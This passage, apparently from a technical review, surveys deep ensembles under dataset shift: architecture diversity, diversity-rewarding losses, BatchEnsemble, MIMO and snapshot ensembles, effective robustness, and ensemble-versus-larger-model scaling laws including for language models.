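| SimCLR | Training method | 75.6 | 12.8 | 78.4 |
| CLIP-S | Method and dataset | 75.7 | 16.9 | 80.4 |
| ALIGN | Method and dataset | 75.5 | 23.0 | 83.4 |

On average, pairs of models made less correlated errors and were more accurate the more their training procedures differed. Changing the hyperparameters helped little, as the best of those pairs reached 77.5% accuracy, hardly more than a pair that differed only in seed.

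The ViT and the heavy-dropout network are almost equally accurate, so comparing them shows when disagreement is useful. Both disagree with the ResNet-50 more than a second seed does. But the heavy-dropout network is right and the ResNet-50 wrong on only about 4% of the images, compared with more than 6% for the ViT. Heavy dropout increased disagreement mainly by adding errors, and pairing that network with the ResNet-50 worked less well than pairing two ordinary seeds. The ViT made up for its own errors by correcting more of the ResNet-50's.

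CLIP was better at recognising manufactured objects, and the ResNet-50 was better at recognising plants and animals. Each network tended to be more confident than the other on images that only it classified correctly, so averaging their predictions often gave the correct answer. Two networks that differed only in their seeds did not show this pattern.

Because of this, even a much weaker network can help. Adding a version of CLIP with 63% accuracy to the ResNet-50, which had 76%, raised accuracy to about 78%. But adding the ResNet-50 to stronger networks had mixed results, raising accuracy from 84.7% to 85.5% for one and lowering it from 90.2% to 89.0% for another.

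All these figures measure accuracy on clean ImageNet images, not calibration or performance under shift. CLIP and ALIGN were also trained on far more images than the ResNet-50, so part of the improvement probably comes from the additional data rather than from diversity.

### Forcing strong networks to disagree

If less correlated errors help, it seems natural to train networks to disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried this with 574 ensembles on four image datasets. They trained the members together and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. One of their four versions minimises

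$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{NLL}(p_m) + \gamma\, G .$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary ensemble training. A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement and a positive one penalises it. At $\gamma = -1$, the loss equals the NLL of the averaged prediction.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. For three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% at $\gamma = -0.5$ and 70.2% at $\gamma = -0.9$. Penalising disagreement maintained or improved the performance of 74% of the large-network ensembles. The same trends appeared in NLL, Brier score and ECE, and in accuracy on CIFAR10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10.

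Most of a strong classifier's predictions are already correct and confident, and more disagreement on these can only do harm. Suppose four networks each give the true class a probability of 0.98. They can disagree only if at least one lowers it. If one drops to 0.60, $G$ rises from 0 to 0.02, but the members' mean NLL rises from 0.02 to 0.14 and the ensemble's NLL from 0.02 to 0.12. The reward would be useful if it affected only the images that the ensemble gets wrong, but those test images can't be identified during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement had increased.

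Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so rewarding diversity does them less harm. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and large regression ensembles did benefit from the reward. But diversity doesn't always help outside classification. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that starting image-generating diffusion models from more widely spread weights made their outputs more varied but did not improve the ensembles.

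Using different architectures can make members disagree without this kind of penalty. So Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles of four independently trained networks, each from networks of similar quality. For a given member quality, ensembles that mixed architectures were generally somewhat better than ensembles of a single architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly the same predictions. This held on clean images, on ImageNet-C and on CINIC-10, a shifted test set for CIFAR-10.

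The results of Zaidi and colleagues and those of Abe and colleagues are compatible because the two studies compared different kinds of networks. Zaidi and colleagues compared small networks from one family of architectures, where variety can matter more than small differences in quality. Abe and colleagues compared networks of very different strength, where using a better network helped more than adding variety. Someone choosing from a pool of trained networks should therefore look first for strong ones and then for variety among those of about equal strength.

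### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Before crediting an improvement to diversity, a study has to rule out other causes, such as better individual members, more computation and more careful tuning. Matching the members' accuracy on clean images is not enough for a test under shift, because two architectures that are equally accurate on clean photographs may differ in accuracy on foggy ones.

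*ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of segmentation in farm images, credits varied data augmentation with making an ensemble more robust and better calibrated under shift. The comparison ensembles used no augmentation, and their members differed only in how training progressed. Augmentation can make a single network more robust, so the advantage may come from better members as well as from greater variety among them.

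The amount of computation can also differ greatly. Neural Ensemble Search trained 400 networks for each CIFAR dataset, which took about 267 GPU hours, while ten seeds of a known architecture need ten training runs. The larger pool also gives greedy selection more networks to choose from. To test whether this explained the advantage, Zaidi and colleagues applied greedy selection to a large pool of seeds of one architecture on Tiny ImageNet. When each method trained 400 networks, the mixed architectures still did better, and the evolutionary algorithm did better even with 200.

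Choosing an architecture for the expected shift can matter more than mixing architectures. In another experiment, Zaidi and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10 at corruption strength 5. Three copies of the architecture with the best validation loss had an error rate of 46.3%. The error fell to 37.1% with three copies of an architecture chosen on corrupted validation images, and to 32.5% with three different architectures chosen on such images. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came without mixing architectures. At strength 3, however, the single architecture chosen on corrupted images did slightly worse than the one with the best validation loss (28.3% against 27.1%), while the mixed ensemble reached 22.0%.

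Studies would remove most of these ambiguities by giving every ensemble they compare the same access to shifted validation data, the same number of trained networks and the same selection procedure. They could then report the members' mean NLL and $G$ separately on the shifted test data, to show whether an ensemble improved because its members were better or because they disagreed more.

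## Tests of cheaper ensembles such as BatchEnsemble, MIMO and snapshots

The main practical objection to deep ensembles is that four networks need four times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as one. Some methods reduce these requirements by letting the members share weights or a training run. But members that share too much can end up making the same predictions, in which case averaging them achieves little.

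### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members a single weight matrix $W$ in each layer and let each member rescale it. Member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ with one entry per input and $s_i$ with one entry per output. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, which means that its rows are all multiples of one another. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 weights, so four independent networks need 4,000,000. BatchEnsemble needs the 1,000,000 shared weights plus 2,000 numbers for each member, or 1,008,000 in total.

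The program never has to build $W_i$. It multiplies the layer's input by $r_i$, applies the shared weights, multiplies the result by $s_i$ and applies the usual nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$y = \phi\big((W^\top (x \circ r_i)) \circ s_i\big).$$

All members can therefore run together in one batch. In training, Wen and colleagues split each batch of images among four members, so each member saw only a quarter of it. To compensate, they trained the ensemble for 50% longer than a single network.

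To make a prediction, BatchEnsemble makes four copies of the image, one for each member. This takes as much computation as processing four images, so it saves time only on hardware with spare capacity. Wen and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble made predictions three times as fast as four separate networks. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, found no such saving on their chip, where BatchEnsemble took 2.55 milliseconds per image and a deep ensemble took 2.54.

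On clean CIFAR-100 images, BatchEnsemble reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for a single network and 81.0% for an ensemble of four independent networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wen and colleagues mainly compared BatchEnsemble with Monte Carlo dropout. The two were about equally accurate at every level of corruption, but BatchEnsemble was better calibrated on average as the corruption increased. Combining the two methods gave results competitive with a deep ensemble's.

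### MIMO and other ways of dividing one network

MIMO ("multi-input multi-output") fits several ensemble members into one ordinary network. Havasi and colleagues changed only the first layer, to take three images at once, and the last, to produce three outputs. During training the three images are unrelated, and each output has to classify its own image. The other images don't help with this, so each output learns to ignore them. The loss is the sum of the three negative log-likelihoods. At test time all three inputs receive the same image, and the prediction is the average of the three outputs.

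To check whether the members were separate, the researchers varied one input at a time and recorded which hidden units responded. Almost every unit responded to only one input. The members' predictions also differed about as much as those of independently trained networks. In a control network with three outputs but only one input, the outputs were nearly identical.

The changes added 0.03% to the parameters of a Wide ResNet and increased prediction time from 0.632 to 0.639 milliseconds. But training took about as much computation as training a deep ensemble, because it ran for more epochs and repeated each example several times within a batch.

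The members also share the network's limited capacity. On CIFAR, performance peaked at two to four members. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was too small to hold even two independent members, so Havasi and colleagues fed both inputs the same image 60% of the time, which let the members share features. *Ex uno plures* (2021) reports that as few as three members can make a ResNet-18 significantly less accurate on CIFAR.

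Packed-Ensembles and Masksembles divide a network more explicitly. Packed-Ensembles split each layer into groups of units, with no connections between groups, so several thin networks run side by side as one. Four groups, each with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, have 1,000,000 weights in total, the same as one 1,000 by 1,000 layer. Masksembles give each member a fixed mask that switches off some of the units. The more the masks overlap, the more weights the members share.

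### Snapshot ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, took all the members from one training run. Normally an engineer lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, until the network settles into a solution. With snapshots, the program saves a copy at that point and then abruptly raises the learning rate again. The larger steps push the network out of its solution, and it settles into another. A common schedule sets the learning rate $t$ steps into a cycle of length $L$ to

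$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{L}\right),$$

which falls from $\alpha_0$ to zero. In an example from *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), a budget of 25,000 steps is split into five cycles, giving five snapshots. Restarting from a higher learning rate disturbs the weights more and may make the snapshots more diverse.

Training a snapshot ensemble takes no more compute than training one network, but each snapshot gets only part of the training budget. Huang and colleagues reported error rates of 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 17.4% on CIFAR-100. They did not test on the standard corruption benchmarks, which appeared two years later. Some indirect evidence suggests that snapshots are less diverse than independently trained networks. Fort and colleagues found this lower diversity in samples from a Bayesian method that also repeatedly raises and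 lowers the learning rate.

The table gives approximate resource use as a multiple of what one network uses. MIMO has two or three members and the other methods have four.

| Method | Training | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.5 to 4 | 1 | 4 |
| MIMO | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Snapshots | 1 | 4 | 4 |

BatchEnsemble's training time depends on whether each member sees all the data. When Zamyatin and colleagues showed every image to every member, training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

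### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, proposed a common scale for such methods: the number of independently trained networks that would perform equally well. They measured performance by log-likelihood after temperature scaling, because comparisons at badly chosen temperatures can produce almost any ranking. If method $m$ averages $k$ predictions, its deep ensemble equivalent is

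$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \,\},$$

where CLL is this calibrated log-likelihood and $\text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l)$ is its value for a deep ensemble of $l$ networks. Values between whole numbers come from linear interpolation. Suppose deep ensembles of two and three networks score −0.70 and −0.68. If dropout with 50 passes scores −0.69, its equivalent is 2.5 networks.

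On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, most of the methods needed dozens of predictions to match a handful of independent networks. Dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation matched the fewest. SWAG and fast geometric ensembling, which collects networks from around one solution, did better, and snapshot ensembles did best. On the CIFAR datasets, the number of independent networks that a snapshot ensemble matched grew almost in proportion to the number of snapshots. On ImageNet it soon levelled off, which Ashukha and colleagues attributed to a poor choice of learning-rate schedule. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent networks, and the researchers suspected that the independent networks needed more training.

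The researchers kept the cycle length fixed for these snapshots, so each additional one required another cycle of training. The high scores therefore show that restarts can produce useful members, but not that they can do so within a single network's training budget.

The study used only unshifted data, and the equivalents could differ under shift. A method whose members all make the same errors in fog might match a deep ensemble of three networks on clean photographs but barely beat a single network on foggy ones. Calculating the score under shift would also require labelled shifted data, because Ashukha and colleagues fitted each temperature on one half of the test set and scored the method on the other.

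### Results on corrupted images

Havasi and colleagues compared several of the methods on corrupted images, using a Wide ResNet for the two CIFAR datasets. MIMO and the control network had three outputs, and the ensembles had four members. Each member of the "thin ensemble" was an independent network with half the usual number of filters, so the four together had about as many parameters as one full-sized network.

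| Method | Time (ms) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | NLL | ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.63 | 76.1% | 1.05 | 0.153 | 51.4% | 2.70 | 0.239 |
| Control, one input | 0.64 | 76.6% | 0.97 | 0.144 | 52.1% | 2.34 | 0.156 |
| MIMO | 0.64 | 76.6% | 0.93 | 0.112 | 53.7% | 2.28 | 0.129 |
| BatchEnsemble | 2.55 | 77.5% | 1.02 | 0.129 | 54.1% | 2.49 | 0.191 |
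| Thin ensemble | 0.82 | 77.2% | 0.84 | 0.089 | 53.7% | 2.19 | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.54 | 77.9% | 0.81 | 0.087 | 54.1% | 2.27 | 0.138 |

BatchEnsemble was nearly as accurate as the deep ensemble, but it reduced ECE only a third to a half as much. MIMO gave better probabilities than BatchEnsemble on both datasets and was four times as fast.

The thin ensemble had a lower NLL and ECE than either of them. On CIFAR-100-C it also beat the full-sized ensemble on both scores. It's the simplest of the efficient methods, since it needs no special layers or training procedure. How one shrinks the networks may matter, though. Wen and colleagues made their small networks shallower instead of thinner, with 14 layers instead of 32. On clean CIFAR-100 images, an ensemble of four reached only 79.1% accuracy, while BatchEnsemble reached 80.3%.

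Much of MIMO's improvement on CIFAR-100-C seems not to have come from diversity. The control network's outputs were nearly identical on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, yet on CIFAR-100-C it achieved almost nine tenths of MIMO's reduction in NLL. Averaging near-identical predictions can't explain that reduction. Longer training may be part of the reason, since the control and MIMO trained for 250 epochs and the single network for only 200. Diversity probably mattered more on CIFAR-10-C, where the control achieved less than a quarter of MIMO's reduction in ECE.

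On corrupted ImageNet images, MIMO with two members was more accurate than a deep ensemble of four networks, at 43.3% against 42.1%. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.106, about the same as the single network's 0.105 and about twice the deep ensemble's 0.051. BatchEnsemble's ECE was 0.110.

### Why two 2026 studies of BatchEnsemble disagree

Zamyatin and colleagues concluded that BatchEnsemble behaves like a single network. In their ResNet-18 tests under the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions, BatchEnsemble's ECE was 0.308, compared with 0.323 for the single network and 0.206 for the deep ensemble. Its accuracy was 54.7%, slightly below the single network's 55.8%. Disagreement among its members, measured by mutual information, was 0.008, versus 0.088 for dropout and 0.176 for the deep ensemble.

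They found the same lack of diversity in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. The BatchEnsemble members almost always chose the same class, even on corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and the cosine similarity between their weights was close to 1. They also proved that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those a deep ensemble can reach. The proof alone is weak evidence about predictions, because the same is true of many methods with fewer free parameters, and the measured disagreement between members is much stronger evidence.

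Rescaling individual filter weights instead of whole channels raised disagreement under the strongest corruption to 0.039 and lowered ECE to 0.275, but accuracy fell to 52.1%.

Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks than Zamyatin and colleagues, and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs rather than 75. Zamyatin and colleagues think this largely explains why their own results were worse. Figures from Havasi and colleagues give this some support. BatchEnsemble achieved 36% of the deep ensemble's reduction in ECE on CIFAR-10-C with a much larger network and 250 epochs, compared with about 13% with the smaller network. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers only the strongest corruptions.

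Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. They tested ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series. Most of their networks had just two hidden layers of 32 units. To create a shift in the tabular data, they picked the two most influential numerical features and moved every training row in the top or bottom 2.5% of either one to the test set. These rows made up about half of the test set.

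On Californian house prices, the shift raised the root mean squared error from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, but to 0.54 for the single network and dropout. On a shifted census dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, BatchEnsemble beat the deep ensemble on NLL, Brier score and ECE. It also had the lowest NLL on both time series (monthly electricity production and daily temperatures). Some of the other comparisons are less informative. For example, all the methods had similar errors on the diabetes data, and the breast cancer dataset has only 569 patients.

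BatchEnsemble did well here in networks far smaller than a ResNet-18, so network size alone cannot explain the conflict. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image, make it harder for the members to differ. They acknowledge that this does not explain the MNIST result, which came from a network without convolutions.

Another possible reason is that the members in the tabular study shared a smaller fraction of their parameters. In a layer of 32 by 32 weights, the vectors of ten members add 640 parameters to the 1,024 shared weights. On the census data, BatchEnsemble had 65% more parameters than a single network (7,584 against 4,610), compared with under 0.5% more for the ResNet-18 and roughly 8% more for the MNIST network.

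The starting values also differed. Wen and colleagues, like Blørstad and colleagues, filled the vectors with random signs, +1 or −1, so that two members' weights have an expected cosine similarity of zero at the start of training. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives a starting similarity of about $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$. Their members therefore began much closer together, and training may never have separated them. Blørstad and colleagues found that orthogonal vectors were no better than random signs, but they did not compare random signs with the Gaussian start. Rerunning the CIFAR-10 experiment with random signs would be an easy test of this explanation.

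The studies also emphasize different measurements. On the shifted census data, BatchEnsemble scored better than the deep ensemble even though its members disagreed less than a third as much (0.009 versus 0.031). Its members must have been better individually, perhaps because sharing weights limits overfitting. On two other shifted datasets, breast cancer and speech sounds, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's. The tabular results therefore show that BatchEnsemble can predict well under shift, but not that it reliably reproduces a deep ensemble's disagreement.

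More disagreement among ensemble members was not clearly better either. On the shifted house prices, the deep ensemble's average predicted variance was 0.417, about 13 times its mean squared error, while BatchEnsemble's was 0.111, about three times its own mean squared error. The deep ensemble still had a slightly better NLL, so a few extreme rows may have inflated its average variance.

### Ensembles made from one trained network

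Some methods avoid repeated training by building the members from an existing network. The version that needs the least compute trains several output layers on the same frozen features. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on correlated activations between these layers. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 0.090 with this penalty, 0.135 with an older penalty on the weights, 0.119 for a single network and 0.035 for a deep ensemble. The paper's other tests concern out-of-distribution inputs, so they don't show how calibration changes on shifted data.

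*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) tests an ensemble method on shifted data. The method randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares to keep that layer's outputs on a sample of training inputs close to the original ones. Repeating this with different random changes produces an ensemble whose members nearly agree on familiar inputs but can differ on unfamiliar ones, where the refit may no longer correct for the change. Without the refit, the random changes also damage predictions on familiar data.

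The main test used 11 simulated robots and similar systems. Each network learned to predict a system's next state from data recorded under an expert policy, and Quint then tested the network on data from random actions. The new method had the best NLL on eight of the 11 systems and an average rank of 1.55, compared with 3.00 for deep ensembles, but the difference in rank was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, the method failed badly on the humanoid robot, where its uncertainty was usually higher on familiar data than on data from random actions.

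Once the original network was trained, building 50 members took less than two seconds, so the whole ensemble was about 47 to 62 times faster to build than a deep ensemble of the same size. Prediction was no faster. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new ensemble took 7.53 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.26 for a deep ensemble of the same size.

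## Ensembles compared with one larger network

An engineer with enough compute to train and run five networks could use it for a single larger one instead. Whether the ensemble is the better choice depends on what it is compared with. Its NLL and Brier score are mathematically guaranteed to be at least as good as the average of its members' scores, and in most of the corruption experiments its accuracy and calibration were also better than its members' average.

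It is harder for an ensemble to outperform a larger network than one the size of its members. The larger network can be chosen to match either the ensemble's accuracy on unshifted data or its compute. Matching accuracy tests whether ensembles handle shift in a way that single networks can't, while matching compute is useful to anyone with a fixed compute budget. The two comparisons can give different results, because a network that matches an ensemble's accuracy may need much more or much less compute.

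### Effective robustness

Networks that do better on an ordinary test set usually also do better on shifted data, so high accuracy under shift may only reflect a better network overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two. One plots each ordinary network's shifted accuracy against its unshifted accuracy and fits a line $\beta$ through the points. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that line:

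$$\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{unshifted}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose single networks with 92% accuracy on unshifted data reach 82% on shifted data, and each extra point of unshifted accuracy adds 1.5 points under shift. This trend predicts 85% under shift for an ensemble of these networks with 94% unshifted accuracy. If the ensemble reaches 85%, it is three points better than its members, but its effective robustness is zero because a single network with 94% unshifted accuracy would do equally well. The same paper calls the three-point improvement relative robustness and argues that a useful method should have both kinds of robustness, but few of the classifiers it tested did.

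### Ensembles on the single-network line

In their 2022 paper, Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles rise above the line. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture. They also trained or collected five seeds each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet ones, and built seed ensembles from four of the five. For mixed ensembles, they sorted the existing networks into groups of similar accuracy and drew four at random from each group. They also included cheap ensembles made with Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO. (The paper names BatchEnsemble too, but its model counts list only the other two.)

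The main shifted test sets were ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's procedure, and CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's classes but takes its images from ImageNet. Seed, mixed and low-compute ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. The mixed ensembles' extra variety gave them no effective robustness.

On ImageNet, a straight line explained 99.4% of the variation in shifted error among single networks and 99.5% among ensembles, and at least 98% for NLL and Brier score. The CIFAR-10 fits are looser. They are also harder to check because the paper prints identical regression results for CINIC-10 and CIFAR10.1, so one set is evidently a copy of the other. Under the strongest artificial corruptions, the single networks' results did not follow a clear line, but they still overlapped with those of the ensembles.

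Calibration did not fit the scheme as well. A single network's ECE on unshifted data said little about its ECE on shifted data, so there was no line to rise above. The researchers therefore used a related measure that squares the gap in each confidence bin:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\big)^2}.$$

On CIFAR-10 this gave a usable trend, and ensembles followed it except on CIFAR10.1, where their ECE was somewhat better than that of single networks with similar ECE on unshifted images. On ImageNet the networks split into two groups by architecture, and a single line explained only about a tenth of the variation. The evidence that ensembles have no effective robustness is therefore much stronger for accuracy and the proper scores than for calibration.

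The result also depends on how one matches ensembles with single networks. The NLL plots match them on unshifted NLL, not accuracy. A larger network that has the same accuracy as an ensemble but is more overconfident has a worse NLL before any shift, and the trend predicts a worse NLL under shift too. The ensemble would then be the better choice under shift, even though it has no effective robustness.

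### Gains on the same images

An ensemble and a larger network could have equal average scores but improve on different images. To check, Abe and colleagues started from a single ResNet-18 and measured how much each image's Brier score improved with an ensemble of four, and how much with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network. A second comparison started from VGG-11, an older convolutional network. The accuracies were close, in per cent:

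| Ensemble | Test set | Ensemble accuracy | WideResNet-18-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR10.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| VGG-11 | CINIC-10 | 67.9 | 68.8 |

In the ResNet-18 comparison, images that benefited from ensembling mostly benefited from a wider network too. The correlation between the two gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1.

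These correlations are inflated because both gains are measured from the same starting network. Even if the three models' scores on each image were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.5. As a more informative check, the researchers replaced the ensemble with a second single network, or the wide network with a second ensemble, and found no statistically significant difference in the pattern of gains. So the gains from an ensemble and a large network were about as similar as those from two models of the same kind.

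Disagreement among ensemble members determines how much averaging improves the Brier score. Abe and colleagues therefore conclude that disagreement is also an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction. This fits the random-feature theory, in which an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model make the same predictions.

### Why wider networks did not help in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's filters brought no benefit under medium to heavy corruption. This does not contradict the 2022 finding that a suitable single network can match an ensemble, because they did not choose the wider network to match the ensemble's unshifted accuracy. The line predicts better results under shift only for a network that has also improved on unshifted data, and extra filters alone do not ensure that.

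The shifts also differed. The 2019 control used artificial corruptions, for which the line is least reliable when the corruption is strong, while the clearest results from 2022 come from newly collected photographs.

Even given the results of both studies, ensembling has a practical advantage. Anyone who has trained one good network can train four more the same way and expect an improvement. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match the ensemble's performance is not always straightforward.

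### Image classifiers at equal cost

Several studies from 2020 compared ensembles with larger networks using equal resources, all on unshifted data. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed for each prediction in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020). To reach 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, eight narrow Wide ResNets needed 80 million operations, while one network four times as wide needed 150 million.

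The ImageNet experiments used EfficientNets, a family of networks that increase in size from b0. Ensembles of b0 networks were much less accurate than a single b1 for the computation required, but two b3 networks were more accurate than one b4 and needed fewer operations. The researchers left out the special data augmentation in the original EfficientNet recipe to see the effects of overfitting. Overfitting probably hurts the largest networks most, so this choice may have favoured the ensembles.

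*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found the same pattern. Ensembles used compute more efficiently than the largest EfficientNets and ResNets, but small single networks did better than ensembles that used the same amount of compute. The paper suggests that large networks have low bias and high variance, and that averaging reduces the variance.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, held the total number of parameters fixed instead. They trained VGG and Wide ResNet networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuning weight decay and dropout separately for each width. Over a wide range of parameter budgets, including some smaller than one standard network, an ensemble of several medium-sized networks had lower NLL after temperature scaling than a single wide network.

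They also derived how NLL falls as members are added. If $\mu$ is the average probability that networks from different seeds give to the true class of an example, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance, the expected NLL of $M$ members is approximately

$$-\log\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 M}.$$

As with the Brier score, the part that averaging can remove shrinks as $1/M$, though in the experiments it shrank slightly more slowly. The fitted curves were regular enough that six trained networks sufficed to predict the best, or nearly the best, way to divide a budget.

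The studies differ on the largest networks. Kondratyuk and colleagues found that the advantage of ensembles grew with network size, whereas Lobacheva and colleagues found that very wide networks gained less from averaging. Lobacheva's group suspected too little regularisation, but could not rule out that wide networks' predictions differ less from one another.

None of these experiments tested dataset shift. However, if an ensemble is more accurate on unshifted data than a single network that uses the same amount of compute, and both lie on the same line relating unshifted to shifted accuracy, the ensemble should also be more accurate under shift.

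### Visible and invisible error in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, extended the equal-cost comparison to models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Even a perfect model of text would have some loss, because writers are not fully predictable. Call this floor $E$, the members' average NLL $\bar L$ and the ensemble's NLL $L_{\text{ens}}$. The members' avoidable error then splits into two parts:

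$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

Averaging the members' log-probabilities reduces error by an amount that depends only on how much the members disagree. The error that remains after averaging cannot be determined from their disagreement. It includes mistakes that all members share, for instance because each one is too small to learn some pattern.

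The study covers 72 combinations of publicly released models. In some combinations the models differ only in random seed, while in others they also differ in training recipe or architecture. The researchers added their own family of models that predict text one byte at a time, with 0.86 million to 170 million parameters. The main test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data.

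Disagreement fell slowly as the members grew, roughly in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in each member and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making the members ten times as large therefore reduces their disagreement by 17% to 37%. In the byte-level models, disagreement also changed little with further training data after an initial phase.

The invisible part appears to fall faster, with an exponent $\alpha$ that is larger than $\gamma$ in every family:

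| Models | $\gamma$, visible part | $\alpha$, invisible part |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seeds | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide trained on C4, seeds | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide trained on Dolma, seeds | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Delphi, seeds | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Byte-level models, seeds | 0.082 | 0.170 |

Each fit uses few model sizes and is sensitive to which ones are included. The Pythia row uses three sizes, and adding two smaller ones lowers its $\gamma$ to 0.138.

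If these trends are right, disagreement between an ensemble's members reveals a growing share of their avoidable error as the models get larger. The measured disagreement does not depend on $E$, but the share does, and the true value of $E$ is unknown. The estimate is 0.317 nats per byte (nats are the units of NLL with natural logarithms), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. With the highest value, the share in the Delphi family rises from 9% at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion. With the lowest, it rises only from 7.6% to 8.7%. In both cases, most of the avoidable error does not show up as disagreement, so low disagreement does not mean that little error remains.

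Disagreement was still useful for finding where a model was wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict how each member's error varied across passages. At the largest Qwen size, disagreement explained 54% of the variation and a single model's entropy explained 10%. At the largest Pythia size in this test, the figures were 35% and 27%. For the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

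### When an ensemble should overtake a larger model

An ensemble beats a larger model when the gain from averaging exceeds the gain from the extra size. Suppose $S$ members have $N$ parameters each, and one model with $SN$ parameters trains on the same data. If a member's loss depends on size through a term $aN^{-\alpha}$ and its disagreement is $cN^{-\gamma}$, the ensemble wins when

$$\Big(1-\frac1S\Big)\,c\,N^{-\gamma} \;>\; a\,\big(1-S^{-\alpha}\big)\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

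Both sides shrink as $N$ grows, but the right side shrinks faster because $\alpha > \gamma$. Beyond some size, the ensemble must therefore win:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{a\,(1-S^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1-1/S)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)} .$$

The crossover comes later if the ensemble and the single model use the same training compute and each model trains on the best amount of data for its size. The single model then has only $\sqrt S\,N$ parameters but trains on $\sqrt S$ times as much data as each ensemble member.

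The proof is sound, but its prediction holds only if both power laws continue far beyond the models tested. The exponent $1/(\alpha-\gamma)$ also magnifies small errors in the bracket. If $\alpha-\gamma$ is 0.1, a 20% error there changes $N^*$ about sixfold.

Uncertainty about $E$ alone makes the range of each predicted crossover very wide. For two Pythia models compared with one larger model trained on the same data, the predicted crossover is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. The largest Pythia seed ensemble in the main fits had members of 405 million parameters. For DataDecide at equal training compute, the predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member, and the largest measured members had 1.3 billion.

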